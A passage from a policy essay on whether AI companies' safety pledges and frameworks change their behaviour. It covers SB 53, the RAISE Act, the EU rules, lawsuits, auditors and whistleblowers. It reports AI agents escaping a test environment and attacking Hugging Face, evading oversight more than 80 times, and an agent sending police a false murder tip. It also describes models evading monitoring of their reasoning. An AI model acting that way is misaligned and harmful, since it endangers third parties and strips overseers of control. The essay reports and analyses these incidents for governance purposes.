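Researchers could learn more by scoring companies before and after a pledge and including some that never signed. Suppose signatories' scores rise from 40% to 60% while those of similar nonsignatories rise from 20% to 35%. Signatories would probably have gained 15 of their 20 points without the pledge, which leaves an effect of 5 points. King and Lenox used this approach when they compared changes among members and nonmembers before and after 1990. Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators could be used the same way if someone rescored the 16 companies on what they had published by June 2023 and added companies that didn't sign. Researchers could also study the White House accord of September 2026 this way, since they can still use archived documents to check what its six signatories did beforehand.

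Comparing how signatories and other companies change after a pledge assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which is hard to defend when the signatories include nearly all the leading developers. It also assumes that the pledge doesn't affect companies outside it. If Anthropic adopted a safeguard because of a pledge that Google hadn't signed, and Google then copied the safeguard, comparing the two would show no effect even though the pledge had changed both companies. With so few companies, one unusual case can also change the result.

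Comparisons within a single company avoid some of these problems. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to adopt certain safeguards unilaterally but kept other promises. If its work on the dropped items slowed over the next two years while its work on the rest continued, the promises had probably affected its work. If nothing changed, the promises may have been unnecessary, or the company may have kept up habits they had created. Because Anthropic dropped the promises it found hardest to keep, researchers would have to compare items of similar difficulty.

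Another way to test whether a framework changes behavior is to compare models just above and just below a capability threshold. If it does, the models above should get much stronger protection, even though the two groups are almost equally dangerous. But companies rate their own models, and the pressure to rate them below the threshold, which Karnofsky described at Anthropic, could distort the comparison. An unusual number of models just below a threshold would suggest this distortion, but there are too few models so far to detect such a pattern.

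An experiment could test whether scrutiny makes companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues gave companies a score of zero on about 224 items. Researchers could choose half of these at random, ask the companies about them, and announce that they will publish the answers. A year later, they could check whether companies had improved more on those items than on the others. The replies would also help to distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted without disclosing it. However, companies might improve on all the items, which would hide the effect, and the test would measure the effect of following up on a pledge rather than of making one. It would work better with climate targets, where researchers could choose among hundreds of companies.

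The most direct evidence is what a company planned before it made the pledge. If an OpenAI budget from June 2023 gave alignment research 3% of the company's compute and one from August gave it 10%, the pledge probably caused much of the increase. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after a pledge on what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they changed course. Such a report would be much more convincing if the company had given its existing plans to an outside party before signing, because it could otherwise understate what it had already intended to do.

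## Law, auditors and insiders as checks on published policies

Before 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Regulators can't tell from a framework whether a company obeys it, so the law's effect depends partly on outside inspectors and on employees willing to speak up.

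### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

Most of California's SB 53 applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

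The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing and the dangers of using models inside the company. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company could comply on outside testing, for instance, by describing very modest testing. Once it publishes that description, it has to follow it.

When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. It can do this in a system card. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain the kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

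The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. Late in the process, legislators added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that they also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

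In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The rule may not cover a model that hacks another business without hurting anyone, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

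OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In a letter to the state, OpenAI (2025) suggested treating a company as compliant if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI now thought the rules should go beyond reporting.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If a company left four required assessments out of its reports on each of three models, that could be three violations or twelve.

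### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish a framework and adhere to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

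The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. Tech Jacks Solutions gives 2 August 2026 as the enforcement date for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforcement from August 2026 |
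| **Main duty** | Publish a framework and comply with it. | Publish a framework and adhere to it. | Assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code write a framework and report on each model to the regulator. |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's financial regulator | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

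For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules. The regulator may therefore be able to demand more detail than companies would volunteer.

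### Misleading claims and puffery

Older consumer and securities laws also apply to safety claims if the claims are specific enough. Courts call a vague boast "puffery" if no reasonable customer or investor would rely on it. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, but "We monitor every test continuously" is a factual claim, and a company could be liable if it were false and mattered to the people who heard it.

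Massey Energy, an American coal company, made both specific claims and general assurances about safety. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, a federal court let shareholders sue over its safety statements, including injury rates that the shareholders said were false. A court can check an injury rate against the company's records much more easily than it can check a general assurance.

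A company faces more legal risk for false statements in a share prospectus than in a system card. In the United States, it can be liable for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if it made an honest mistake, and the statutory protection for cautious forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. This gives companies a reason to include bad news, which may partly explain why Anthropic was less reassuring about automated AI research in its prospectus than in the system card it had published the day before.

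Florida is testing how far consumer law applies to AI companies' safety statements. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026). The Attorney General's Office alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. "Safe" is rather vague on its own, so the claim may depend on whether the state can identify more precise assurances.

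### The case of the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog that caught xAI missing its deadline, has also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first charge concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous".

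In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its official framework under California's law. It covers four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For all but manipulation, it describes tiers of increasing danger, from 1 to 3.

The second charge came in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had released three models since May without publishing a tier for any of them: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards instead used ratings from the older Preparedness Framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules but, once they have set them, "you have to follow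 through with it".

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

Readers lose little from the missing tiers for hacking and biological weapons, because OpenAI's descriptions of tiers 2 and 3 match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking can therefore place it in tier 3.

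Readers can't do this for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI systems that improve themselves, but has no general category for systems that escape human direction, which is roughly what OpenAI's models had done in July. A model belongs in tier 2 for loss of control if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was much harder to read than its predecessor's, so outsiders had good reason to want to know Astra's tier.

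Whether the omission broke the law is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it room to skip them. But it also wrote that when deciding whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", so it may have assigned tiers internally and kept them private. The framework contains no explicit promise to publish them, but SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under a framework, and a tier seems to be such a result. A violation is plausible, and the attorney general could learn a good deal by asking OpenAI for its internal assessments of the three models.

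By early December there was no sign of official action over the missing tiers themselves. California was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and served it with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law.

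California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws, not SB 53. But the case concerns whether OpenAI's conduct matched its statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI gave those assurances, they look too specific to dismiss as puffery.

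A spokesperson said the suit singled OpenAI out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

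### One document for regulators, another for the company

OpenAI has some practical reasons for keeping two frameworks. California and Europe each have their own definitions of serious risk and apply their rules only to models above certain amounts of computing power. OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to use different definitions and sometimes to go beyond the law. Its legal department oversees changes to the newer framework.

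Anthropic has made the same division. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

Keeping two documents also lets a company leave its most demanding promises in the one that is harder to enforce. For example, OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model is in the older Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI had kept training Astra in breach of that rule, the attorney general would have had to argue one of two things to use SB 53: either that both documents form OpenAI's legal framework, or that the company had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk. The first argument has some support, because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

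SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law's requirement to justify changes probably did not apply, because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, but Anthropic published its reasons anyway.

### Does enforcement make policies vaguer?

A law that penalises companies only for breaking their own rules may encourage them to write vague ones. A company can clearly break a promise to test every model for 30 days, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" testing. OpenAI has one framework from before SB 53 and one from after, so the two texts can be compared.

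| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
| **Thresholds for hacking and biology** | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
| **Safeguards** | Defined standards for High and Critical models | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no fixed set for each tier |
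| **At the most dangerous level** | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | No requirement to halt |
| **If a rival is less careful** | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under stated conditions. | No provision |

OpenAI describes dangerous models as precisely as before and covers more risks, but it is much less specific about what it will do about them. This fits the argument, although OpenAI is only one company and the second document was meant to supplement the first, not replace it. Some of the text also became firmer. OpenAI now promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, as the law requires.

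The changes to companies' voluntary policies fit the argument less well. Competition better explains why Anthropic loosened its policy. The change came seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the company had begun discussing the rewrite internally months before the governor signed the law.

California's fines are also too small to give companies much reason to be vague. If a company released five models a year and had a 10% chance of breaking a precise rule with each release, its expected fines would be at most $500,000 a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Subpoenas, lawsuits and bad publicity probably worry companies more.

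Lawsuits could also discourage companies from warning the public. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and use them as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise executives to say less about these risks in interviews.

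A company can also get into legal trouble for leaving a serious risk out of a share prospectus. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Anthropic disclosed this days before listing its shares, when it had an obvious reason to reassure investors. Laws that penalise omissions can therefore lead companies to describe risks frankly. If the law penalises only broken promises, companies may respond by making weaker promises.

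Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum requirements, as New York's regulator may be able to do. Another option is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. A company couldn't escape such a rule by wording its policy carefully. But Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage companies from letting others download their models. Strict liability also does little about disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

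### Inspectors inside the companies

SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside audits, but it does not require the audits themselves. In autumn 2026, companies began to give outsiders access under voluntary agreements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, groups that test AI models or study how they work inside.

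The White House accord had no dates when the companies signed it in September. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

| | Who sets the scope | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
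| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic grants the access, which is broad enough to leave METR considerable choice. | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR. Anthropic has no veto. |
| **OpenAI's four assessors** | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it. | OpenAI, to protect confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI may ask them to delay. |
| **Auditors under the accord** | The accord gives broad outlines. The details presumably depend on each company's contract. | No announced rule | No announced duty to publish |

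Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work full time inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so their reports on Claude may be less independent than METR's.

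OpenAI's right to request delays could matter if an assessor found a problem shortly before a release. The assessor can refuse, but may be reluctant to if it wants to be invited back. Redactions do less damage when readers know where text was removed and whether the removal affects the conclusion. Disputes over the framing of outside tests show why such disclosures are worth specifying in advance.

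The accord is weaker than either arrangement as a source of public information. The companies' other dated commitments are to form an internal safety team, announce a roadmap for technical controls, put minimum standards in place by 31 January and aim for a board committee meeting by then. None commits them to publishing an auditor's findings, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a similar concern that an OpenAI policy proposal called for audits before the necessary testing methods and certified assessors existed.

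Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. The government has been firmer about incidents. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had filled in visa applications and sent police a false murder tip, the White House ordered the leading companies to immediately disclose any similar cases they knew of. Kahn considers this the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies.

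### Employees as sources

Employees can notice broken rules that an inspector never asks about. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

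To report a company under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The second ground makes published frameworks more useful, because the law requires companies to follow them. An employee who knew that OpenAI had skipped an assessment required by its framework could report it without having to show that anyone was in danger. A breach of a voluntary policy might not qualify.

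The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, who have nevertheless obtained some of the most useful evidence. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Emails written before an accident are good evidence of what a company knew because the writers couldn't have tailored them to fit what happened later, although a leaker can still choose which ones to pass on.

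Public resignations usually contain less detail. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

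Leaving a well-paid job is expensive, so a resignation is fairly good evidence that the person means what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon could observe Anthropic from the inside but not OpenAI. His departure is also better evidence of how he judged the companies than of how large the danger is, since people with similar fears have stayed. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, for example, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% that same month.

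Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention from readers of OpenAI's system cards because he knew how the company produced its safety reports. But "broken" could mean that managers overruled accurate findings, that staff had too little time or that people treated each other badly. Only the first would directly imply that the published reports were wrong. Naming a report and describing what the company changed would give outsiders something to check.

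A large company will also lose some unhappy employees even if it is careful. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the company is careful and a 0.3% chance if it is careless. The chance of at least one protest resignation is 63% at the careful company and 95% at the careless one. A reader who started at even odds and heard of at least one resignation should be about 60% confident that the company is careless. Hearing of three or more would raise this to 88% if the employees decided independently, but colleagues often influence each other.

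On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many left, outsiders would learn something from the number of departures, but the companies would have fewer employees who might object to a misleading system card or report a broken rule.
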